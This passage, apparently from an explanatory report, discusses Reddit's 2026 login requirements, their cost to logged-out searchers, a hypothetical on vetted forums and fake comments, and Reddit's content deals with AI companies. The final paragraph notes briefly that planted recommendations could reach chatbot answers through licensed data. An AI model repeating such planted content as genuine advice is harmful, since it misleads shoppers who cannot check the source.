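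Reddit says that people who arrive from a search engine will still see the page they clicked on. McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, expects the login requirement to hurt them anyway, because many people without accounts add "Reddit" to their searches to avoid machine-made pages. In response to a similar worry, Huffman said Reddit would "have to test and find the right balance", starting outside the United States. The results may be hard to interpret, because referrals from search were falling by more than a million a week in October, before any test.

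An earlier restriction gives some idea of how such measures affect readers. In July 2026 Reddit closed its older, simpler design to logged-out readers, and McKay reports that even registered users now need an account more than six months old to use it. Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, describes searching Reddit for answers written by real people and reaching a login screen instead. Reddit blamed scraping and automated traffic. The newer design stayed open, so Cole K could still read the threads there, though not in the design he or she preferred.

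A fully private forum would also hide its threads from non-members. Suppose that admitting only vetted members cuts the share of fake comments from 30% to 10%. The range of possible support among genuine commenters then narrows from 43 percentage points to 11, by the formula given earlier. Members can learn much more from the discussion, but outsiders who search for it learn nothing. A site can avoid this by vetting only those who post and letting anyone read, although scrapers can then copy the threads too.

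Reddit plans to keep selling AI companies access to its content, and already has deals with Google and OpenAI. A planted recommendation could therefore still reach a chatbot's answer after the login rules change. A shopper without an account who tried to check who wrote the recommendation, and what else they had posted, might find only a request to sign in.
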